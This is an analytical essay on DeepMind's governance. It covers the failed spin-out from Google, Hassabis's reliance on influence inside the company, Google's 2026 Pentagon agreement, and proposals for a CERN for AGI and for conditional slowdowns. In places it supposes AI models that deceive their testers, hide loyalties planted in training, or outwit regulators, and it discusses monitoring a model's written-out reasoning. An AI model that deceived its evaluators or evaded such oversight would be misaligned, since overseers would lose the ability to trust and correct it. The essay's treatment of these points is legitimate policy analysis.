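Both accounts could be true. Lawyers often rewrite each other's drafts, and a company can accept an idea in a term sheet and then resist the specific clauses that would take away its control. Olson had good sources among people who believed they had a deal, so her version may reflect what the founders told them. The marked-up reply that Mallaby describes suggests that the deal was less settled than the staff thought. Either way, the founders had told hundreds of people about a separation that Google could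 still refuse.

The talks went on for almost four more years. Page, DeepMind's strongest supporter at the top of Google, had trusted Hassabis and given him a great deal of freedom, but he stopped running Alphabet at the end of 2019 and Pichai took over. In April 2021 Hassabis told the whole staff that the negotiations were over and DeepMind would stay. Olson said that most of them were very disappointed. In the interview she wasn't sure whether the meeting was in 2020 or 2021, but her Wall Street Journal report from May 2021 dated it to late April.

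The reason Google gave DeepMind was that independence made no sense after all the money it had spent, according to The Verge. That is a reasonable position for a company with shareholders. Google had paid at least $600 million for DeepMind and covered its losses for seven years. Under the plan, it would have paid $15 billion more, given up control, and received a licence to technology it already owned.

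A better argument for refusing, though nothing suggests that Google made it, was that an independent DeepMind would have added one more developer to the race. Google wasn't going to give up AI, so Google Brain would have carried on, and two teams that already competed inside one company would have become separate organisations. A company that owned both could at least tell one of them to wait. The founders could answer that a parent company that makes its money from advertising was more likely to tell both to hurry, as Google did after ChatGPT's release.

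DeepMind's statement to The Verge is the main on-the-record confirmation from the time that there were talks about structure. A spokesperson said that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy. The statement doesn't mention a term sheet or any plan to leave Alphabet. Readers have to trust Olson's anonymous sources for the $15 billion and the names on the board. Mallaby was better placed to learn what the founders wanted, since he could ask two of them, but they also have the most reason to remember the attempt as serious.

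Once independence was ruled out, Google assigned the review of DeepMind's work to its own Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives. In the case of the deceptive assistant, Google would then have been judging its own request. Hassabis then trusted influence inside the company instead of legal structures. That influence depends on who holds which job. When he gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, several engineers told Fortune they feared that the long-standing firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

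## Influence inside Google in place of legal independence

After the talks with Google ended in April 2021, Hassabis came to think that legal safeguards had been the wrong goal. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he told Mallaby. He had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning it would hold even if DeepMind and Google didn't trust each other. He decided to put the energy he had spent on the negotiation "into creating real trust", so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up.

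He reached this view only after Google had refused him the alternative, which is a reason to check it carefully. But some of his experience supported it. DeepMind's safety board had met once, and two of the outsiders he invited to that meeting later backed a competitor.

### The case against boards

Hassabis complains that independent directors have their own agendas, which founders can't be sure of in advance. He also told Mallaby that an independent board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch".

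He thinks charters have a different fault, which is that people write them too early and draw the lines in the wrong places. DeepMind's sale to Google gives examples of both kinds of mistake. A contract covering only AGI would have missed a deceptive assistant that nobody yet counted as AGI, and the ban on military use would have stopped DeepMind from helping an army defend its networks. By April 2025 Hassabis thought DeepMind had "a moral duty" to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, as he told Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

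An insider can also act earlier than a board. If DeepMind's researchers found an assistant deceiving its testers, a chief executive could assign more people to the problem months before anyone had set a release date. Outside directors would probably hear about it at a meeting after the product was finished, when they could only approve or reject it.

The best evidence for Hassabis's view came from OpenAI, more than two years after he adopted it. OpenAI's non-profit board had clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who removed him lost their seats. The board's legal power was not enough because it couldn't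 run a laboratory without the staff or Microsoft's computers.

The OpenAI case shows that legal power can fail, but not that trust would have worked better, because the directors acted after they had stopped trusting Sam Altman. Either they were right about him and OpenAI's problem was a leader whom nobody could remove, or they were wrong and were the kind of board that Hassabis warns about.

Influence inside Google can replace a veto only if Hassabis notices the danger, cares about it more than about the competition, persuades Google to accept a loss, and still holds his position when all this happens. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind until June 2026, doubts that insiders are well placed to do this. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he accepts that a board might fail in a crisis, but argues that an executive faces the same crisis with worse incentives. The executive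 owns shares, has friends among his colleagues and identifies with the company, and nobody outside the company can see what he did.

### One laboratory under Hassabis

An independent DeepMind couldn't have stopped Google Brain from building a model that DeepMind had held back. Their merger in April 2023 removed that problem. In *Google DeepMind* (2023), Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would lead development of Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and was to work with Hassabis on a new series of models. If Hassabis now decided that a model needed another year of testing, his decision would apply to both former teams.

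By staying, Hassabis gained the leadership of Google's merged AI lab, which he could not have got by leaving. Google may have chosen him partly because it trusted him, since it could have put someone else in charge. But the merger came five months after ChatGPT, when Google had declared a "code red" to protect its search business, and in announcing it Pichai promised faster progress and research that would power Google's products. Google gave Hassabis more power when it needed him to help it catch up, which is little evidence of whether it would have let him use that power to slow down.

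The new job also gave him a conflict of interest. When he ran a research laboratory that sold almost nothing to the public, he could have asked Google to delay a product without losing much himself, but now that he ran the unit that made Gemini, a delay would hurt his own results. He had less leverage over Google, too. In 2017 the founders could imagine leaving with most of the people who had made DeepMind valuable, but a walkout from the merged unit would have left Google with many of Brain's researchers and a working Gemini team.

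Google got ahead for a while. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare a code red of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One DeepMind engineer told her that since that summer Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. None of the engineers she quotes describes the lead as a chance to test for longer.

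### The Pentagon agreement

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department pressed AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google had its own reasons to refuse. It had promised DeepMind in 2014 that the military would not use DeepMind's technology, and in 2018 Hassabis, Legg, Dean and DeepMind had pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

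Turner tried to hold them to this. He thought Pichai could ignore a hundred engineers but not the loss of one irreplaceable person, so in late February he organised a petition to Dean, which more than 250 staff signed within days. Dean later signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to resign. Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders cared about these issues and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. They were asking him to rely on trust, much as Hassabis recommends. Turner wrote them a memo predicting that Google would sign.

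He also wrote a 25-page alternative. His contract terms would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. These terms answer part of Hassabis's complaint about charters, since poorly written limits can be a reason to write better ones. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled the body but would have had to disclose doing so to the company's AI staff in a yearly report.

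On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner says that Google never announced the agreement internally and that he learned of it from a group chat.

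The agreement lets the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes wording that The Information obtained. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. If a commander used Gemini to choose targets with very little human checking, Google probably wouldn't know, and if it did, it could complain that this was against the spirit of the agreement but couldn't stop him.

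Turner thinks the agreement matters for AGI as well as for war. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which Shah and Dragan, in their essay for the DeepMind Institute, want developers to preserve. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was giving the Pentagon API access, which normally means a customer sends requests to the provider's computers. Turner guesses that these computers are in the military's own data centres, cut off from Google. If so, Google's safety staff can't read the model's reasoning, and he doubts the military has people trained to do it.

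### What Hassabis said, and when

Hassabis told Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles," in an interview published on 27 April 2025, exactly a year before Google signed, though critics often quote the remark as if it were his answer to them. He was defending the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI Principles that February, a decision he had announced in a post with a co-author. In his view, the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He defended the same decision in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying, "We're the same people who we were yesterday."

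That is a fair summary of relying on trust, where the people are the guarantee and the written list is secondary. Turner answers that the point of a principle is to bind people beforehand, so that they can't argue their way around it when the benefits look large. He has the stronger argument about the wording, since the old list named things that Google would not do and the new one doesn't. He also says that, in practice, Google can't weigh the benefits of a use against its harms if it has agreed to any lawful use and never learns which ones the military chose.

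Hassabis doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the agreement since Google signed it. His most relevant known remarks were at a staff meeting that Claw Times dates to January 2026, before the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon reached a crisis. According to TechSpot, he said he was comfortable with Google's position and thought the company should help elected governments with work such as cyber defence and protection against biological threats.

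It is unclear whether Hassabis opposed the terms, but the result was the same either way for employees who had relied on their managers' assurances. If he opposed them and Pichai overruled him, his seat gave him little influence on a subject where DeepMind had made one of its clearest promises. If he agreed with Pichai, he may have plenty of influence, but the promise lasted only as long as he believed in it. His remarks in January make agreement more likely, although he could be comfortable with cyber defence and still dislike "any lawful government purpose".

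Google had reasons to sign. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and Fortune (2026) notes that Google could argue that refusing would have brought serious legal and business risks. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. A written promise alone probably wouldn't have done better, because the 2014 promise was reportedly part of the sale agreement but still lapsed.

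The comparison with Anthropic is awkward for Hassabis because Anthropic's leaders refused despite serious consequences, and no parent company could overrule them. That suggests independence matters, but they may just have cared more about these particular limits. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Open dissent seems to have had some effect on the Pentagon, at least for a few weeks. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered that it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. The Google signatures on the brief for Anthropic added to their concerns. A later letter to Pichai came too late to matter much. More than 560 employees published it only hours before news of the agreement broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

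Turner left on 9 June without another job. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), he calls for binding contracts, independent auditors and, eventually, legislation, because "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". TechRadar reported that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, had also resigned over the military contracts. In May, a group of DeepMind's London staff had begun campaigning for a union, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. These employees wanted a say in the company's decisions that didn't depend on its goodwill, which Hassabis had stopped asking for.

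### From chief executive to chair

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026, and nobody took over the title. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Pichai told staff that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on "actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis would advise on models and research and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, who now reports to Pichai, also took charge of frontier research and the Gemini app.

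The change may have given Hassabis more freedom. He wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He no longer has to answer for Gemini's release dates, so he could now argue for a delay without the conflict of interest that the merger had given him. He is handing the models to someone he has worked with for more than thirteen years and in whom he has "total confidence". The DeepMind Institute, which opened the following month, fits this reading.

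Several DeepMind engineers saw it as a further step in Google's absorption of the laboratory. One told Nolan it was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google denied that power was moving to Mountain View and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership. Google also promises DeepMind autonomy in research, but this is less than the founders wanted in 2017. It lets the laboratory choose what to study but leaves open who decides when to release the results.

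In The Information, Martin Peers argued that the news didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. Some of what Nolan heard supports him. One engineer had never seen Hassabis walking around the Gemini area of the office, though Google insisted that he was present and worked across both time zones. If Peers is right, Hassabis had less power before August than his title implied, so he lost less when it changed.

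Suppose Gemini's next version deceives its testers, and Kavukcuoglu wants to release it in three weeks while Hassabis wants six more months. As chief executive, Hassabis could have told Kavukcuoglu to wait, and Pichai would have had to overrule the head of his own AI laboratory to release it. Now Kavukcuoglu can go ahead unless Pichai stops him, so even if Hassabis is as persuasive as before, the release happens if he persuades neither of them. This matters even if he rarely gave such orders, because a chief executive's power to refuse affects what other people propose.

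Hassabis therefore lost his authority over Gemini's schedule when he became independent of it. Whether that was a good exchange depends mostly on Pichai, who also has to look after Google's search and cloud businesses. Pichai told staff in the same announcement that they had to "continue to move fast". Hassabis ended his own note by saying that Google had all the ingredients to lead and that he firmly believed it would.

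Dean left Google on the same day, and he did choose a legal structure. He and three other former Googlers founded Discovery Loop as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. Nolan cites Dean's remark to the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor, so the break isn't complete, and no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon agreement. Still, Dean had about as much influence inside Google as anyone, and he decided he could do some things better from outside.

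### A delay for safety's sake

The clearest sign that trust had worked would be if Hassabis stopped a release for safety reasons, even though Google wanted it and lost something by listening to him. A delay that suited Google anyway would prove very little.

There appears to be no public record of Hassabis using his influence inside Google to hold back a model for safety reasons. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, but three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Google for not prioritizing coding, and none of them mentioned Hassabis holding it back. Google's decision to give Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity partners first looks cautious, but Kavukcuoglu was in charge by then and nobody has credited Hassabis with it. An earlier delay affected a safety report, not the release of a model. In August 2025, when Hassabis was still chief executive, British lawmakers accused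 Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the late report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported.

The closest case is Google's withdrawal on 11 February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. So Google can turn down military work for reasons of conscience, and Turner credits it for that. But the credit belongs to the review process, which is a governance structure, though a weak one that Google controls. The review also had a specific project to examine, whereas the agreement Google signed in April lets the Pentagon choose new uses for Gemini without any such review.

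Hassabis may have stopped things that nobody outside Google has heard about. An adviser who wins an argument in private has good reasons to keep quiet about it, especially if he wants to win the next one. The lack of a public example is therefore only modest evidence that trust failed. That lack is a more serious problem for any joint approach to AGI, because OpenAI or a foreign government can't rely on restraint it can't see. Google could make some of this restraint visible by publishing each year how often its safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one.

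## The proposal for a CERN for the last steps to AGI

Even if Google had let Hassabis hold Gemini back for years, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese labs could have carried on. His best-known idea for getting all the labs to be careful together is an international body modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He has raised it in interviews since 2023 but doesn't seem to have published a detailed plan. Its proposed purpose has since shifted from studying AI safety to building AGI.

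### From studying safety to building AGI

Hassabis, then chief executive, described an early version in October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reported that he wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose scientists assess climate research for governments. According to the longer quotation in OODA Loop, this would be followed by "a Cern for AI safety" that did research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to audit AI. None of these bodies would have built AI. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023) notes that he thought none of the comparisons was "directly applicable". He thought the systems of the time weren't dangerous, but the next few generations might be.

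By August 2024, he wanted a CERN for the final few years before AGI, as he said on Google DeepMind's podcast. This is much more demanding than a laboratory that studies safety, which can exist alongside Google and OpenAI. A laboratory that takes the last steps to AGI would have to replace their work on those steps or compete with it.

In 2025 he talked mostly about how hard it was to get countries to cooperate. At the Paris AI summit in February, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement, he told Axios that rules for AI had to be international and that this seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He compared the problem to climate change and had no specific plan for solving it. In June he told an audience at the SXSW festival in London that cooperation looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO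 says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*. Neither report mentions a CERN, but he hadn't given up on the idea.

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis about a pause, and he brought up CERN again. He said it had always been his dream that the best minds would do "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his answer, in which he also wanted philosophers, social scientists and economists to help work out what people want from AGI. The body would then have to consider how society should use its work, which a physics laboratory doesn't have to do.

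A few months later, he described the plan as something that should have happened. In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Abram asked him what had been gained and lost through the commercial race. "In my ideal world", he said, scientists would have worked together on the later stages, making sure they understood each step, even if this took a decade or two longer. In the meantime, people would have benefited from specialised systems like AlphaFold, which might have led to cures for cancer or new energy sources. He said this collaboration hadn't happened because language turned out to be easier than researchers expected and ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular. He called himself a "pragmatic engineer" who had to deal with the world as he found it.

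He still told Abram that he would love to see countries and leading labs cooperate on safety, which is closer to what he wanted in 2023. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted him calling international coordination "very hard with geopolitics as it is today". That July, he proposed a US-led standards body that he hoped would be a starting point for shared international standards, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

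He did not say in any of these remarks which countries would join the CERN, who would own its computers, or whether Google would hand over Gemini. He also left open who would declare that the last steps had begun and what would happen to a lab that refused to take part.

### Research, building and inspection

Three months before the Guardian interview, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had compared four possible international organisations and been more precise about what such bodies could do. Three of its eleven authors, including Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind.

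Their equivalent of the IPCC would try to get experts to agree on the risks and opportunities of AI. They worried that governments would politicise it and that it would have too little research to assess. A recent IPCC report drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and no comparable body of research existed for advanced AI.

Ho and colleagues' equivalent of CERN is an AI Safety Project, which would do research but not build frontier models. It would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers, and access to the leading companies' models by agreement. This access is the main difficulty, because a researcher who can examine a model closely may be able to copy it or work out how the company made it. Ho and colleagues suggest that some tests only require sending the model questions, and that research into a model's inner workings can often use older models. They also worry about taking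 safety researchers away from the companies. A researcher who left DeepMind for the project might invent a better test for deception, but wouldn't be there when Google decided whether to use it. They suggest that researchers could hold both jobs.

The organisation closest to Hassabis's later idea is what Ho and colleagues call a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would develop advanced AI or buy it from existing labs. Its main purpose would be to give poorer countries access. More speculatively, a neutral group of countries with its own powerful AI could make individual countries less afraid of falling behind in a race. But to be worth joining, the Collaborative would have to share powerful technology, which could be dangerous if misused. Ho and colleagues were also unsure whether this would be a good way to help poor countries, which often lack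 much more than access to AI. They don't suggest that the Collaborative should take over the last steps to AGI from the companies.

Their fourth organisation would set safety standards and might check that countries followed them. At its most intrusive, it would resemble the IAEA, sending inspectors to large data centres but building no AI itself. Countries might refuse to join for fear that others would cheat or that inspectors would learn their secrets. Ho and colleagues point out that negotiations over inspections often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. But training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, which would make it easier for inspectors to detect.

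In 2023 Hassabis put the inspectors last, which makes sense for a research laboratory. But if the CERN is to build AGI slowly, somebody has to check that nobody else is building it quickly, so the inspectors have to start before the CERN does or at the same time.

### What would carry over from CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 under a treaty, and its member states still fund it. They run it through a council, to which each sends two delegates, one representing its government and one its scientists. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, each country has one vote and the council decides by simple majority. The treaty requires CERN to make its results generally available and to have "no concern with work for military requirements".

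A treaty would be useful for an AGI project too. Chatham House notes that CERN's treaty gives it legal immunities and direct funding from governments, so it is better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory. But CERN's founders didn't need the United States or the Soviet Union to sign. Most of the leading AI labs are in the United States and China, so if either country didn't sign, an AGI treaty wouldn't cover many of the people it was meant to slow down.

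CERN's funding model would be harder to copy. Countries pooled their money for CERN because accelerators were too expensive for most of them to build alone, and companies had no commercial reason to build them. Companies do pay for AI computers, because they expect to make money from them. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Building CERN for AI* that a European version would need €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, and note that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in a single year. Governments could afford to match that, but they would be competing with companies for the same chips unless the companies contributed theirs, voluntarily or by law.

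One vote per country would also cause trouble. At CERN, small countries can outvote a large one without taking away anything it needs for its security. In an AGI project, a majority could vote to delay a model built mainly with American chips and researchers, or to share it with countries the United States didn't trust. Washington would probably want a veto, and other members might then see the project as an American lab they were helping to pay for.

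CERN can publish its results because knowing about the Higgs boson gives no one power over anyone else. If an AGI project published its training methods, an outside lab could use them and skip the testing. Ho and colleagues suggest that the project publish its safety research, while its members own or license other discoveries. This is sensible when safety research can be separated from the rest, but a detailed explanation of why a new design is safe may also help someone build it. The project would have to keep some of its most important work secret, and outside scientists couldn't check it.

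The ban on military work would be the hardest rule to keep. Particle physicists can avoid designing weapons, but a model good enough to do a programmer's job can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's software. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and one of Ho's co-authors, has written one of the more detailed plans for a CERN that builds AGI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he calls military use one of the parts he is least sure about. He considers allowing defensive work, which would make it easier for governments to join but harder for their rivals to trust the project.

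The effect of a joint project depends heavily on who joins, as the European proposal shows. Petropoulos and colleagues want an institution that builds trustworthy general-purpose AI, partly so that Europe can catch up economically. Its first members would be countries in the European Union and the European Economic Area, and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join in lower tiers. The institution could be good for Europe and might produce useful safety research. But if the American and Chinese labs carried on, it would add another developer to the race that Hassabis wants to calm.

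### Recognising the last steps

Hassabis's later version depends on people recognising the last steps before anyone has taken them. He told Abram that the field was already in the later stages, and in 2022 he had listed signs to look for, such as an AI system inventing a new scientific theory. But he also told her that he and his colleagues had expected to need one, two or three more breakthroughs before AI could handle language and abstract ideas. They turned out to need only the transformer, with some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on top. Even leading researchers had misjudged how many steps were left, and they could easily do so again.

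Governments are more likely to start a joint AGI laboratory too late than too early. The physicist Louis de Broglie publicly proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, and CERN's first accelerator began working in 1957. An AI laboratory could be quicker to build. Chatham House points out that its builders can add chips and servers in modules, whereas the Large Hadron Collider took a decade and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. Even so, by October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. If governments wait for a clear sign before they begin negotiating, AGI may well arrive before the laboratory is built.

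Starting too early is also risky. If AGI still needed several breakthroughs, governments might stop the companies for years while the project studied designs that nobody would end up using. One way to reduce both risks is to found a research laboratory now and give it the job of building AGI later. Brundage's plan takes roughly this approach. The members would first build data centres secure enough to protect AI models from theft, then work together on safety, and only then combine their efforts to make AI more capable.

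### Whether joint work would be safer

Brundage gives two reasons why a joint project would be safer. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most advanced model. A joint project could have them both work on the same system. It could also take its time if it were far ahead of everyone else. The second reason matters more, because companies could share a lot of safety research without merging, but they can't easily give one another more time.

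However, a few thousand experts in a secure laboratory would miss faults that customers would quickly find. Hassabis told Abram that the race had brought real benefits, including that millions of users reveal things about a system that a company's own testing misses. He also said it let people get used to AI in small steps, instead of meeting AGI all at once.

Public testing is safe for faults that someone can correct, such as a chatbot inventing court cases. It is much less attractive when a model might help people make a pathogen, because the first user to find that fault may also be the first to exploit it. The case for a joint project is therefore weakest for today's products and gets stronger as mistakes become harder to undo. The project could release weaker versions along the way, as Brundage suggests, and keep some of the benefits of public testing.

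Brundage answers "It could be!" to the objection that his proposed CERN would become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He worries in particular about voting rules that lead members to settle for whatever the most reluctant member will accept. If each country could block a safety test that might embarrass its own researchers, the project could be both slow and careless.

### A lab six months ahead

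The plan is weakest if a lab outside the project is already ahead. For example, if that lab were a year from AGI and the project needed eighteen months at full speed, plus two years to study its system before calling it safe, the outside lab would finish two and a half years earlier. The project's care would then do nothing to make the first AGI safe. The extra decade or two that Hassabis described to Abram would make the gap far larger.

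The project could try to overtake the outside lab. Brundage points out that each leading company has much less than half of the relevant computing power and knows some methods the others don't, so pooling these could produce much better models. He argues that with a huge lead, the project could slow down for safety, because a small rival couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety completely. In this example it is too late for that, because two years of testing would require a two-year lead and the outside lab will finish in one year. The members would have had to combine their efforts years earlier, but Brundage wants them to wait until they have good security and a safety plan, since thieves could otherwise steal whatever they built. The project would also have to race for a decisive lead before it could be careful. DeepMind's founders sought such a lead too, but in this project many countries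 would share the decisions.

The members could instead persuade the outside lab to join. Ho and colleagues suggest offering AI models or computing power to countries that accept the rules. Such offers appeal most to those who are behind, and the leading lab already has the better model. But a six-month lead is not very secure when the rankings change within weeks, so the leader might prefer a guaranteed share of a joint AGI to a good chance of building its own. Brundage adds that companies might join to avoid strict regulation or nationalisation. This could work on an American company whose government supported the project, but it would have little effect on a Chinese lab whose government wanted it to win.

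The remaining option is force, most likely cutting off the lab's supply of advanced chips. This could work for a while, but it gets harder the longer the project takes. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from 2022 and 2023 that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $10 billion to train today would cost $100,000 in ten years. The decline might be slower if the best researchers joined the project and stopped publishing. Even at half that rate, the model would cost about $32 million after ten years, which a rich individual could afford.

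A delay of two years therefore looks much more realistic than the decade or two that Hassabis preferred. Inspectors would have to watch a limited number of very large data centres for a short time, instead of a growing number of small ones. But the delay helps only if two years are enough to make AGI safe, and nobody knows whether they are.

### Who controls the result

Even if every lab joined, the members would have to trust whoever controlled the finished AGI. Hassabis's 2024 idea of giving people and nations their own AIs applies only after the project has finished, so until then a small group would control the most powerful technology in the world.

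Brundage replies that putting AI in one place doesn't require giving one group all the power over it. Governments and the public could help decide how the AI should behave and how much risk the project should take, and the most important decisions could require approval from more people. Countries already do something similar with electricity companies, which may have a monopoly but must follow rules about whom they serve. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI project that broke the rules, unlike an electricity company, might be able to use its own technology to outwit the regulator.

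If members of the CERN vote on decisions, a country with a secret AGI project could join, vote for more testing each time the question came up, and use the delay to catch up. To address this, Brundage suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no competing project to protect. They would have less reason to cheat, but they would depend on experts to explain the choice, and some of those experts would work for the countries that wanted the delay.

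A joint project would also be the world's top target for spies, so Brundage would start with security. He considers dividing the methods among teams so that no single leaker could reveal them all. He admits that too much secrecy between teams could make the project impossible for outsiders to trust. For example, a researcher who saw only a third of the training process couldn't assure her government that nobody had given the model a hidden loyalty to another country. However, spies already have several targets, because several companies hold similar models. One very secure laboratory might be safer than six ordinary ones, but a single theft from it would be worse.

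### Rival countries and easy promises

When people object that rival countries won't cooperate, Hassabis usually agrees that they aren't cooperating now. At Davos he said that it was no use for one company, one nation or even the West to act alone "unless the whole world agrees, at least on some kind of minimum standards". He added that this lack of cooperation would have to change if scientists were to take the final steps to AGI carefully. Brundage also accepts that trust between the United States and China is very low, but he argues that nobody can ignore either country. He wants more work on ways to verify agreements, so that governments can find out what is possible before they rule it out.

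CERN's history is only somewhat encouraging for an AGI project. Its founders were mostly Western European countries that were already learning to work together after the Second World War, and they pooled their efforts on physics with little direct military value. Chatham House thinks it is harder to start such a body now. It also cites the CERN council's suspension of Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as an example of how the council can protect the organisation from a state's actions. CERN could carry on without Russia, but if an AGI project expelled a major power, that country's researchers would go home knowing many of the project's methods, and the expulsion would have created the outside competitor the remaining members most feared.

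Hassabis risks very little by supporting the idea because the obstacles are so large. *Hassabis on the future of AI* quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who complained that Hassabis's Davos answer on a pause was easy to give, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree. Likewise, Hassabis can sincerely want a CERN for AGI while Google goes on competing, and he will never have to hand over Gemini if nobody builds the CERN.

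Hassabis has returned to the idea for about three years, which is some evidence that he means it. When he spoke at Davos, Google had recently taken the lead with Gemini 3, so it had more to lose from sharing than it would have had later in 2026. But none of his remarks included an offer from Google, such as specific computers it would contribute or a commitment that its researchers would join if OpenAI and Anthropic sent theirs. He may not have had the authority to promise either, since the computers belonged to Google and Pichai would have made the final decision.

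## Slowing down on condition that others do too

A conditional slowdown is a promise to slow or pause development if the other developers do the same. Google would give up much less than it would for a CERN for AGI, because it would keep Gemini, its computers and its researchers and only have to slow its work. A treaty would bind governments, which would then have to control the companies in their jurisdictions. A lab can pause unilaterally without anyone's agreement, but it risks everyone else carrying on. A conditional promise avoids that risk and can be made in one sentence, so a company that says it wants a slower race has little excuse for not making one.

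The labs could agree to very different things. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and "pacing" to not strapping a rocket engine onto it. Hassabis talked about a pause in January 2026 and endorsed pacing in September.

### The hunger strike and the answers at Davos

In September 2025 two protesters, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They wanted Hassabis, then chief executive, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies also stopped. A company spokesperson replied that safety was a top priority, but Hassabis didn't make the promise, and both men ended their strikes.

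Four months later, at Davos, Emily Chang asked him whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought he would. He added that it was no use for one company, one nation or even the West to act alone.

The protesters' condition covered perhaps half a dozen companies, while Chang's also covered every country, so a single government's refusal would leave Google free to continue. Another difference is that Hassabis was saying what he would favour, whereas the protesters wanted the company to make a commitment, which would probably have needed Pichai's approval.

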